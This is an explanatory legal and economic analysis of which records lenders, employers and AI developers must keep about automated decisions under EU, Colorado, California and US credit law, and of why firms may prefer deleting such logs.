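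Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce her credit profile. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

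For the refused loan, such an answer might be: "With an income of 52,000 dollars, you would have scored 63." The court asked for the procedure actually used, so the lender needs the preserved version 3.2 or a saved calculation to give this answer honestly.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the claimant's interest in access, case by case. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. Cen and colleagues want American judges to take a similar approach, in which somebody independent sees the material before deciding whether the claimant may see it.

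The officer's involvement may be an obstacle for her. Article 15(1)(h) clearly covers decisions that seriously affect someone and are based *solely* on automated processing, and the lender will argue that a person made this one. In 2023 the same court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An officer who approved the refusal after 40 seconds and changed nothing probably drew strongly on the score of 41, but the applicant would need the record of his review to show that.

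Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human is involved. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

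The lender could try to satisfy Article 86 by writing that the system scored her 41, that its policy is to refuse anyone below 50, and that an officer reviewed the file. All of this is true, but she still would not know about the income figure of 5,200. Whether the "main elements" must include that figure is open to interpretation. She would do better to request a copy of her data at the same time and compare it with the lender's explanation.

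Neither right would let her see other applicants' files, which she would need to show that the system treats women worse. An American claimant can in principle get that evidence through discovery, but may have to litigate for years, as Mobley has.

### When the record clears the deployer

Records can also settle a case in the lender's favor. Suppose the applicant had typed 5,200 on the form herself. With both income figures on file, the lender could show in minutes that its software had copied what she entered. Or suppose the digit did go missing, but version 3.2 scores her at only 46 with the correct income. The lender would have to admit the error, but could show that she was below the cut-off anyway. If she claimed that she was denied the loan because of her religion, the lender could test the claim on the preserved model. A lender that had deleted its records would have to rely on the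 officer's word.

CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, won a discrimination case after going through discovery. Its software had flagged a disabled man, Mikhail Arroyo, over a 2014 shoplifting charge that was below the level of a misdemeanour and had already been dropped. His mother and a housing group sued. Cen and colleagues report that CoreLogic had to produce its offence categories, training materials, overall flagging rates and the landlord's exact settings, but not its source code. After a ten-day trial, the judge rejected the housing-discrimination claims. In 2026 an appeals court agreed that CoreLogic had not legally caused the landlord's refusal, and it reversed a small award over the company's failure to hand over Arroyo's file.

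The settings probably helped CoreLogic, because they recorded what the landlord had decided. They look worse for the landlord, which had set the software to show its leasing staff only that a criminal record existed, without the details. CoreLogic may also have benefited from recording race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, because nobody could then compare what share of all applicants of each race it flagged.

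Workday is now using records in its defence as well. In its filings, it compares 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not, and argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. Showing whether the features made any difference would require comparing rejection rates, adjusted for the jobs and the people who applied. The plaintiffs have been trying to get most of the records needed for that comparison.

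## What laws and standards require deployers to keep

Most of the records in these disputes exist because a company found them useful, but a growing number of laws now require companies to keep them. People often call these laws "logging requirements", a term that combines three separate duties: to build a system that can log, to keep the logs, and to show them to someone. A lender could keep logs for years without having to show them to the applicant. It could also be required to give her a copy of everything it holds about the decision on her application, but have nothing to give because no law required it to keep records.

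### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can demand the developer's logs. None of these articles lets a loan or job applicant see the logs. She would have to use her right to a copy of her personal data, or ask for an explanation under Article 86.

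Article 12 also requires the logs to cover events that help people spot when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor it after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes all concern how the system behaves in general, and none of them is to explain a single refusal. Suppose the loan system logged every error message and each day's average income and score. Its developer could argue that this is enough to notice when something goes wrong. But the dropped digit affected 1 application in 200 and removed nine tenths of the income each time, so it would have lowered the average income by only about 0.45%. Article 12's wording would also let an authority reply that nobody can monitor a credit model properly without seeing what went into it.

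The Act lists what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. A similar list for credit systems would have covered the income of 5,200 and the loan officer's name.

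Developers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank keeps them with the documents it already maintains under financial services law. Our applicant complained after three months, so her log should still exist. If she had complained after seven, the lender would have been required to keep the log that long only if the system's purpose called for it. A longer period seems reasonable for a system that decides on loans people take years to repay, but the Act doesn't specify one.

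Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If version 3.2 runs on the software company's servers, the lender may control only its own record of what it sent and received. European authorities may read "control" more broadly than the American judge in the Workday case did, but unless the contract between a lender and its supplier specifies who must keep a log, each could plausibly say that the other was responsible if it is missing.

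A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Missing evidence may also hurt the company in a lawsuit under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

None of this binds the lender yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for this amendment would not have changed the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore use an older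 model for years without having to keep its logs, although a supplier that updates its models every few weeks might lose the exemption quickly.

### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 doesn't specify which events to log, and two draft standards are supposed to fill that gap. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The European one is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical groundwork, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises the European standard, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

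Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. National standards bodies had voted on the international draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had just reached its last draft stage. In mid-November, the German standards body DIN still listed the European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The other standard did not go out for comment until May.

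CEN-CENELEC's draft sorts the events to log into five groups. Two help people analyse hazardous situations, including risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The other three cover possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. Like Article 12, which it follows closely, the draft has no group for reconstructing one person's decision. An investigator could still use many of these events for that, particularly if developers treat a wrongful refusal as a risk to fundamental rights.

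The draft also sets requirements for deciding which events to log and for continually reassessing that choice, so developers will apparently have to work out part of the list themselves. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Our lender would learn more from it about what to ask a supplier for than about what to record when an officer approves a refusal.

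### Colorado's three-year rule

The first of the new duties to reach lenders comes from a Colorado law that covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. For at least three years after each consequential decision, a deployer must keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" with the law. These records "may include, as applicable," version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of important changes made to reduce risks.

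The statute doesn't expressly require the deployer to keep each input or output. The legislature used firmer language for developers, whose records "include" version identifiers, changelogs and notices of updates. A court would probably assume that the legislature chose "include" for developers and "may include" for deployers deliberately. Other laws can be more specific. California's SB 524, on police reports drafted by AI, requires keeping the AI's first draft.

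How much a deployer needs to keep therefore depends on what it has to prove it did. Colorado's 2024 law would have required deployers to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. The new law drops all three, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A lender that had to prove it took reasonable care would want a lot of evidence about how its model treated people, whereas the new law mostly requires it to send notices and answer requests.

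Those notices do require some records. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe in plain language what role the system played. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data it used. To give her the right version number three months later, the lender must have recorded which version scored her. She can also ask how to correct wrong data, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores, so she could have the 5,200 corrected but not her score of 41.

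The two retention periods may end at different times, because the lender's three years run from the decision and the software company's run from the creation of each record. Suppose the company writes a model's changelog in February 2027, and the lender uses that model to refuse an applicant in January 2030. The lender must keep its records of the refusal until January 2033, but the software company could delete the changelog in February 2030.

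Some deployers have no such duty. Colorado's list of consequential decisions includes health care and insurance, but the law exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. The law also excludes tools used only to summarise information for a human reviewer. The language model in the loan example might have been excluded if it had only written a summary for the officer, but its figures also feed the score.

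Only the attorney general can enforce the record duty, so the applicant can't sue over a missing record. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Nobody can recreate a deleted input, so a lender that lost one might not get the 60 days. But the legislature gave his department only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

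### What the draft rules would add

The attorney general must also write rules explaining the law, and these could matter more to the applicant than the statute's record-keeping section. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (11 August 2026) would entitle her to every piece of personal data used in the decision, including all the inputs about her and the final score. She could then spot the wrong income herself, as she could under the GDPR.

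Her right to receive this data would also give the lender a reason to keep it, because without it the lender would struggle to show that it had answered her properly. But the draft lets a company refuse a request if it has a factual basis for saying in good faith that compliance is impossible. A lender that deletes its inputs after 60 days might try to rely on that exception. Its success would depend on whether those inputs counted as "reasonably necessary" records that it should have kept.

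Under the August draft, a deployer would also break the law if it couldn't explain how the system influenced the decision or accurately give the main reasons. Relying on a saved reasoning trace would therefore be risky for a lender, since the reasons in it may not be the ones that decided the case. However, this rule may not apply to our lender, because a creditor that sends the refusal notice already required by federal law would only have to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights.

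For human review, the draft requires a deployer to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, what the reviewer could find out about the system, the result, and a written justification. These requirements apply only to the review an applicant requests after a refusal, so the officer who spent 40 seconds on the original decision would not have to write anything.

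One provision, which requires the lender to correct wrong personal data "in its existing systems", could even lead it to destroy evidence. If its staff overwrite the 5,200 with 52,000, the applicant's file will be accurate but will no longer show why she was refused. An append-only log avoids this by adding the correction as a new entry.

The draft is also meant to keep documentation from getting lost between suppliers. A company that builds its product on another company's language model would have to obtain the developer's documentation, as far as it reasonably could, and pass it on to its customers.

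The department revised the draft on 6 October. Crenshaw says the revised version still treats the score as personal data that a deployer must hand over on request, a requirement his organisation opposes. He would limit disclosure to the categories of data behind a score, because people could use the scores themselves to work out how a model operates. Our applicant would then learn that the system had used her income, but not that it had used the wrong figure.

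The October draft also gives deployers a new reason to document human judgement. As Crenshaw describes it, the system is presumed to have influenced a decision if its output was about the person affected, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome agreed with it. The refusal at 41 meets all three conditions. The lender could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision showing, for instance, that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises a reviewer who agrees with the system for separate reasons. The objection is fair if the officer had separate reasons and left no record of them, but he could avoid the problem by writing two sentences in the file.

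Business groups asked for changes and more time at the hearing on 26 October, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules. The department had not issued final rules by then. Crenshaw quotes its promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which suggests that a lender with careless records faces little risk of enforcement in early 2027.

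According to Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the 2024 law, and enforcement is suspended. Colorado has since replaced that law, so it is unclear how far the suspension affects the new one. In September, the official page on the new rules, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

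### Employers in California and lenders across the US

California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, are more specific about what to keep. An employer must keep job applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. The last term covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to customise it for that employer. The rules apply even if the software only helps a person decide. If our applicant had been seeking a job, the employer would clearly have had to keep both the income figure the system received and the score.

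These rules are separate from the California privacy rules that start in January 2027, which cover disclosure to individuals. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person will be able to ask, where the privacy rules apply, how a system processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

The most useful record rule for a loan is in Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires a lender to keep each application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, along with any other recorded information used to evaluate the application and copies of the notice and reasons sent. "Information used" should cover the credit file, the language model's summary, the income of 5,200 and the score.

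An exception in the official commentary on Regulation B could have hidden the dropped digit. If a lender enters details from a written application into a computer system and decides mechanically using only those details, it may keep just what it entered. The lender could then keep the 5,200 and throw away the form that said 52,000. The exception probably doesn't apply to our lender, because its officer reviewed the file and its system also used outside data. A lender that removed both the officer's review and the outside data might qualify.

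Regulation B also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, even if it gives the numbers ("you scored 41 and we require 50"). It can say "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which appears on the regulation's own sample form. That reason would accurately describe the model's decision even if the model had used the wrong income figure.

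A loan applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but lenders must keep consumer loan records for only 25 months. Congress extended the deadline for lawsuits from two years to five in 2010, while the retention period stayed the same. A lender can therefore lawfully delete an applicant's file almost three years before her time to sue runs out, unless it has some reason to expect her lawsuit. Losing a record too early isn't a violation if the lender can show that the loss was an unintentional clerical or technical error and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors.

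Banks also follow their regulators' guidance on managing model risk. Under the 2011 version, banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models, with enough documentation for somebody unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. A 2026 revision reportedly leaves out generative AI. If so, it would apply to the scoring model in the example but not to the language model that writes the summary, which is harder to reconstruct. The guidance isn't law and deals with models more than with individual applicants, so the table below leaves it out.

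| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | How long | Who may see it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for credit and hiring) | Automatic logs of events | Developer and deployer, each for logs it controls | At least six months | Authorities | Fine |
| Colorado, deployers (from January 2027) | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Deployer | Three years from the decision | Attorney general | Action by the attorney general, sometimes after 60 days to fix it |
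| Colorado, developers (from January 2027) | Version identifiers, changelogs, update notices | Developer | Three years from the record's creation | Attorney general; deployers receive the notices | Same as for deployers |
| California employment rules | Applications, selection criteria, data into and out of the system | Employer | Four years | State civil rights agency | Violation of state employment law |
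| US credit rules | Application, information used, notice and reasons | Lender | 25 months from the notice | Regulators; applicant receives the notice | Damages or regulatory action, unless the error was unintentional |

In the US, a claimant who sues may also get any of these records through discovery.

### Which parts of the loan record are secure

The next table applies these rules to the twelve fields of the loan record. "Yes" means the rule's wording plainly covers the field once the information exists. "Perhaps" means the answer depends on how a court or regulator reads the rule, and "no" means nothing in the wording requires the field. In the California column, the record is for a hypothetical job application instead of the loan.

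| Field | EU AI Act | Colorado statute | Colorado August draft | California employment | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input as given | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Input as received | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data retrieved | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Model version | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
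| Prompt version | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Settings | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Output | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| What the officer saw | No | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| What the officer did | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Authorisation | No | No | No | No | No |

The AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically about logs, but its text doesn't guarantee that any particular field will be logged. The finished standards could change several of its "perhaps" entries to "yes". For now, a 1970s rule preserves more of the loan applicant's file than either new AI law, because it requires lenders to keep whatever information they used, on paper or in a computer.

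The record of the officer's review has the weakest protection. California's rules and the credit rules require the lender to keep records that already exist, but neither requires it to start recording how long a file was open. Yet the officer's review can determine whether California's privacy rules apply and whether the lender can rebut Colorado's proposed presumption.

No rule in the table requires anyone to keep a working copy of version 3.2, so a lender that obeyed every rule might still be unable to test whether the applicant's real income would have got her the loan.

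## Why a firm may expect records to cost more than they save

Where the law is silent or unclear, the lender's managers can decide for themselves which records to keep. Their engineers would like full records, but there is an argument against having them:

1. People who sue the firm can demand its records.
2. Those records help claimants more often than they help the firm.
3. Courts rarely punish a firm for a record it never made.
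4. Engineers can get most of the debugging value out of a log before the firm deletes it.

If all this is true, a firm that counts only its own costs should either record very little or log everything and delete it within weeks. A manager could reach this conclusion just by adding up the costs, even if they want accurate decisions and nobody at the firm is hiding anything.

### Lawyers already treat AI records as evidence

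US courts apply their ordinary discovery rules to AI records. According to *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025), a client guide from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the opposing party in a lawsuit may ask for prompts, outputs, AI-written summaries, the settings used, and limited log data such as times and the model used. That covers much of the loan record.

*Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026), a sponsored article by two litigators, warns that companies are creating a new kind of discoverable record without their lawyers' control. In one of its examples, the copyright case *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the court held in December 2025 that a party planning to use AI tests as evidence had to hand over all the prompts and outputs from its investigation after the suit began, including failed attempts. Prompts stayed protected if lawyers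 had drafted them and no testifying witness had used them. A lender that wanted to show a jury that religion made no difference to version 3.2 should therefore expect to disclose every run, including any that suggested otherwise.

Their other example is *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in which an executive accused of a $150 million fraud had used Claude to prepare documents that he then sent to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that legal privilege did not cover the documents, partly because Claude's privacy policy told users that what they entered was not confidential. The law is still unsettled. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that a court in another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reached the opposite result within a week.

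Cox and Dabdoub advise companies to do legal work only in approved tools with clear retention rules, and to assume the other side can get whatever employees type anywhere else. They also want companies to decide in advance whether they will ever use AI tests as evidence, and to include prompts, outputs and logs when they suspend deletion for a lawsuit. They and Arnold & Porter describe records mostly as a source of expense, delay and weaker bargaining positions, though none of them tells clients to avoid making records. A manager who read only this advice would find little reason to create more. Most of the advice is about employees using chatbots, so it may not reflect what lawyers tell a lender about its credit model.

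Courts can refuse requests for records. In September 2025, a New York court refused to make *The New York Times* hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The court found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues and said that reviewing tens of thousands of entries, many of them possibly privileged, would be disproportionate. The burden of review would be a much weaker objection to a request for one applicant's own file.

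### Whom the records help

Cen and colleagues write that where courts have compelled disclosure in cases about AI, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement. This supports the view that records help claimants, but the researchers give no rate. In disputes that reach compelled disclosure, the claimant probably also had some reason to expect a flaw.

A defender of record-keeping could answer that most refusals are correct, so most records will support the lender. CoreLogic's settings seem to have helped CoreLogic in this way. If 1,000 refused applicants complained and the lender had wrongly refused 50 of them, its records would support its decisions in the other 950 cases.

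That count is right, and it makes the claim that records help claimants "more often" look false. But the applicant normally has to prove her case, so a lender with no records already wins most of the time. The record makes a likely win cheaper in the 950 cases, but it can turn a likely win into a loss in the other 50. If a record saves the lender $1,000 in staff time and legal fees on each unfounded complaint, and losing a well-founded one costs $200,000, the lender has to clear 200 unfounded complaints to offset one loss. Its managers will therefore care more about how much money is at stake each time than about how often records help.

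### When a court can penalise missing records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. Before its present version took effect in December 2015, several appeals courts let judges tell a jury to assume the worst about evidence that a party had lost through mere negligence. That is no longer possible for electronic material. As *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, explains, a judge now has to work through several questions:

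- **Should the party have kept the information?** The rule applies only if its duty to preserve had already begun.
- **Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it?** Judges do not expect perfection, and they consider the party's resources and its experience of litigation.
- **Can anyone restore or replace it?** If the software company has a copy of the lender's log, the judge cannot use this rule to penalise the lender.
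- **Did the loss harm the other side?** If so, the judge may do what is needed to repair the harm, and no more.
- **Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the evidence?** Only then may the judge presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so (an *adverse inference*), or decide the whole case against the party. With intent, the claimant does not have to prove separately that the loss harmed her.

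Suppose the loan applicant complains, and her lawyer writes to the lender a week later. If the lender still has her log when the letter arrives but forgets to switch off scheduled deletion, it has been negligent and faces only the milder measures. If it reads the letter and then deletes her log, it risks losing the case for that reason alone. The rule doesn't apply if the lender had already deleted the log on schedule before she complained. It also doesn't apply to a record the lender never made, such as how long its officer looked at the file, because nothing was lost.

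Judges seem to follow these limits. Allman (2024) describes the standard for the severe measures as "specific intent", and Mondaq's *Courts Are Closely Following Amended Rule 37(e)'s Limits on Sanctions* found that in the rule's early years courts were not imposing these measures for negligent losses. The judge in *Benavides v. Tesla* also imposed only costs after finding negligence.

The milder measures can still harm the lender. A judge may treat certain facts as established, bar the lender from raising a defence, or let the jury hear how the evidence disappeared. In the loan case, a judge might accept as fact that the lender's system received the wrong income.

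A better objection is that some laws require record-keeping for other reasons. Regulation B makes the lender keep an application for 25 months, so a lender that deleted one after 60 days would have broken the law whether or not it expected a lawsuit. The deletion is not automatically spoliation, but a court may infer intent if the lender knew about the duty and usually complied with it. The court may also conclude that a lawsuit was foreseeable because the applicant is one of the people the duty protects. This objection does not apply to the prompt or the officer's 40 seconds, because Regulation B covers neither.

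The rule may also make it riskier for a firm to negotiate access to material that someone else holds. It applies only to parties to the lawsuit, and a party is responsible for such material only if it controls it, for instance through a contractual right to obtain it. A lender that had bargained for access to old model versions could therefore face a penalty if it let version 3.2 disappear, while a lender that had never asked for access probably could not.

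### What courts did about Google's chats

Google's deletion of employee chats is the best-known test of how judges treat this kind of behaviour, although the chats were not decisions by an AI system. From 2008, Google deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default, unless an employee had turned "history" on. The games company Epic sued Google over its app store in August 2020, and the US government sued over search that October. Google kept deleting chats until February 2023 and left employees to decide which ones to save. According to government filings collected in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, it could have switched off deletion for everyone involved. Google changed the default seven days after the government said it would ask for sanctions.

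In the Epic case, Judge James Donato found before the trial that Google had wilfully failed to keep relevant chats. The Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) explains his response. Google had left one employee to choose which of her chats to preserve, and she testified that she had "no idea" what was relevant. Donato considered ordering the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google, but let the jurors decide whether to assume this. He also barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020, so Google faced no penalty in this trial for its first twelve years of automatic deletion.

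The jury found for Epic, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). The jury had heard 45 witnesses and could consult more than 300 documents, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

The trial also produced an example of a document that may never have been written. An employee who worked on Google's deals with phone makers explained in a chat why she lacked a particular document: "competition legal might not want us to have a doc like that at all". If nobody had written it, Rule 37(e) would not apply, because no record would have been lost. Epic could use her remark only because the chat had survived.

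In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. He wrote that it had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", and was not surprised that the case lacked the blunt messages that had damaged Microsoft in an earlier one. He nevertheless refused to impose sanctions, because they would not change his view of Google's liability, even on the points Google had won. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* quotes him as saying that an adverse inference would not alter his finding that Google lacked monopoly power in search advertising. No one can now find out whether the chats themselves would have altered that finding.

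Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in April 2025, in the government's case about Google's advertising technology. According to Tech Policy Press' *Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*, she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules "may well be sanctionable" but that she did not need to decide because the other evidence already proved the government's case.

Google has argued that it took reasonable steps to preserve evidence and did not intend to deprive anyone of it, and it told The New York Times (2024) that it takes its duties to preserve documents seriously. The three cases suggest that deleting messages during a lawsuit is risky, even for a company with excellent lawyers. Mehta warned that a company leaving preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril" and might not be so lucky next time. But none of the three judges penalised Google for messages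 it had deleted before anyone expected a lawsuit, which is when a lender would delete most of its logs.

### Deleting the log once the engineers have finished

An engineer looking for a fault mostly needs recent data. After fixing the dropped digit, for instance, the lender could have deleted the real applications and kept the corrected import program and a set of made-up test applications.

Early deletion works only if somebody notices the fault before the log is gone, and nobody noticed the dropped digit until an applicant complained three months later. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly logs lose their value for debugging, so the claim that "most" of it survives early deletion is a guess. That guess is more plausible for a system with good alerts than for one that relies on complaints.

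Early deletion also leaves the lender unable to identify some of the people harmed by a fault. Finding them would mostly cost the lender money, through reopened applications and perhaps claims, so a firm that considered only its own costs would not count losing track of them as one.

### The lender's costs under four policies

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much each premise matters. Suppose a large lender wrongly refuses 100 people a year and pays $200,000 to each one who wins a claim. That amount is far too high for a $15,000 loan and would better suit a lost job or home. Keeping records raises the share of these people who win from 2% to 10%. It costs $100,000 a year and saves $500,000 in other ways, such as engineers' time and quicker answers to unfounded complaints.

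| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Successful claims | Payouts | Upkeep minus other savings | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 100 | 2 | $0.4m | 0 | $0.4m |
| Keep records, fix nothing | 100 | 10 | $2m | −$0.4m | $1.6m |
| Keep records, fix faults | 40 | 4 | $0.8m | −$0.4m | $0.4m |
| Log, fix faults, soon delete | 40 | 0.8 | $0.16m | −$0.4m | −$0.24m (a gain) |

Keeping records that lead to no fixes costs the lender four times as much as keeping none, because successful claims rise from 2% to 10%. If they rose only to 4%, the two policies would cost the same. The comparison also depends on the payout. At $50,000 per successful claim, the lender would break even, and at any lower figure it would save money by keeping records. So the argument against records is stronger for decisions that can ruin somebody than for small ones.

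If the lender uses its records to find faults and cuts wrongful refusals to 40, it breaks even compared with keeping no records. This includes the $0.5 million of other savings. Without them, the lender would have to cut wrongful refusals to 15 to break even.

Logging and soon deleting is the best option because the lender makes better decisions while claimants' success rate returns to 2%. At 40 wrongful refusals, it costs $0.64 million less than keeping the records, entirely because of the lower success rate. The result holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about early deletion. If the lender deleted the records too soon to reduce wrongful refusals at all, its net cost would be zero, still better than $0.4 million. If it fixed the faults but lost the other savings, it would pay $0.26 million. It would regret logging only if it lost both benefits and paid $0.5 million.

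Deleting the log could also fail to protect the lender in court. If claimants won 10% of the time without it, the lender's cost would return to $0.4 million. A rule that made missing records as costly as damaging ones would therefore remove the lender's reason to delete the log.

A lender that has never kept records can't fill in this table. It knows that it lost two claims, but not whether it wrongly refused 100 people or 1,000. It may therefore underestimate what debugging would achieve, and keep no log even when one would save it money.

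### What economists say about the incentive to learn

Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, examined a general version of this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He asked when the prospect of paying for harm leads a firm to find out how much harm it may cause. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it saves no money by staying ignorant of the risk. If the lender were under such a rule and every wrongly refused applicant collected $200,000, it would pay $20 million a year without records and $7.6 million with records that cut wrongful refusals to 40. It would then keep records even if its lawyers advised against it.

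Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so its incentive to investigate depends on what courts expect it to know. A lender may do better by not investigating if a court asks only whether it acted reasonably on the information it had, but it can't use ignorance as an excuse if the court asks what a reasonable lender would have found out.

This basic analysis leaves out the risk that a firm's own investigation will make the firm easier to sue. The lender faces that risk because a log that reveals a fault to its engineers can also prove the fault to a jury. The law professor Jennifer Arlen studied this problem, as it applies to crimes by employees, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes but also uncovers others, for which the government can then punish it. If the added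 liability outweighs the deterrence, the company does better to monitor less, and a heavier fine can make matters worse.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Reinier Kraakman extended the analysis to corporate liability more generally and looked for rules that would not leave a company worse off for monitoring itself. They call the added exposure from monitoring the *liability enhancement effect*. In the invented example, cutting wrongful refusals from 100 to 40 saves the lender $0.24 million in payouts, but the higher success rate adds $0.64 million, so its payouts double even though it harms 60% fewer people.

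If a wrongful refusal costs the person refused $200,000, applicants' total loss falls from $20 million to $8 million when the lender fixes its faults. Yet the lender is indifferent between keeping no records and keeping records that prevent this $12 million of harm. Logging and deleting prevents the same harm, so it is much better for applicants as a group than keeping nothing, but fewer than one of the 40 people still wrongly refused each year would win any compensation.

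The analogy with employee crime is imperfect because a lender can correct a faulty import program but can't deter it. All three papers are also theoretical. Economists can use them to work out when a firm would gain by not looking, but would need other evidence to say how many firms have avoided looking for this reason.

### Evidence of motive

That evidence is thin. The clearest document is a 2008 Google memo, which the Justice Department (2024) quoted in its slides for the search trial. In it, Google warned staff that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery", and that others might misconstrue it or take it out of context. Google then announced that chats would be "off the record" by default to avoid keeping them inadvertently.

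The burden of reviewing records could also explain this memo. Kent Walker, the Google lawyer who co-signed it, testified in the Epic trial that the company had been producing 13 times as many emails per employee as the average company and felt overwhelmed, according to San Jose Inside's *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*. The memo itself mentions reviewing millions of pages for lawsuits and regulators. A company would delete the same chats whether it wanted fewer pages to review or fewer damaging pages.

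There is even less evidence about AI decision records. Axon, whose software drafts police reports, has publicly linked disclosure to its decision not to save drafts. There seems to be no published survey of lenders, employers or hospitals on why they don't keep fuller records of their AI systems' decisions. Their answers might be unreliable anyway, because the harshest penalties under Rule 37(e) depend on intent. A company that deleted logs to frustrate claimants would be unwise to admit it, even in an anonymous questionnaire.

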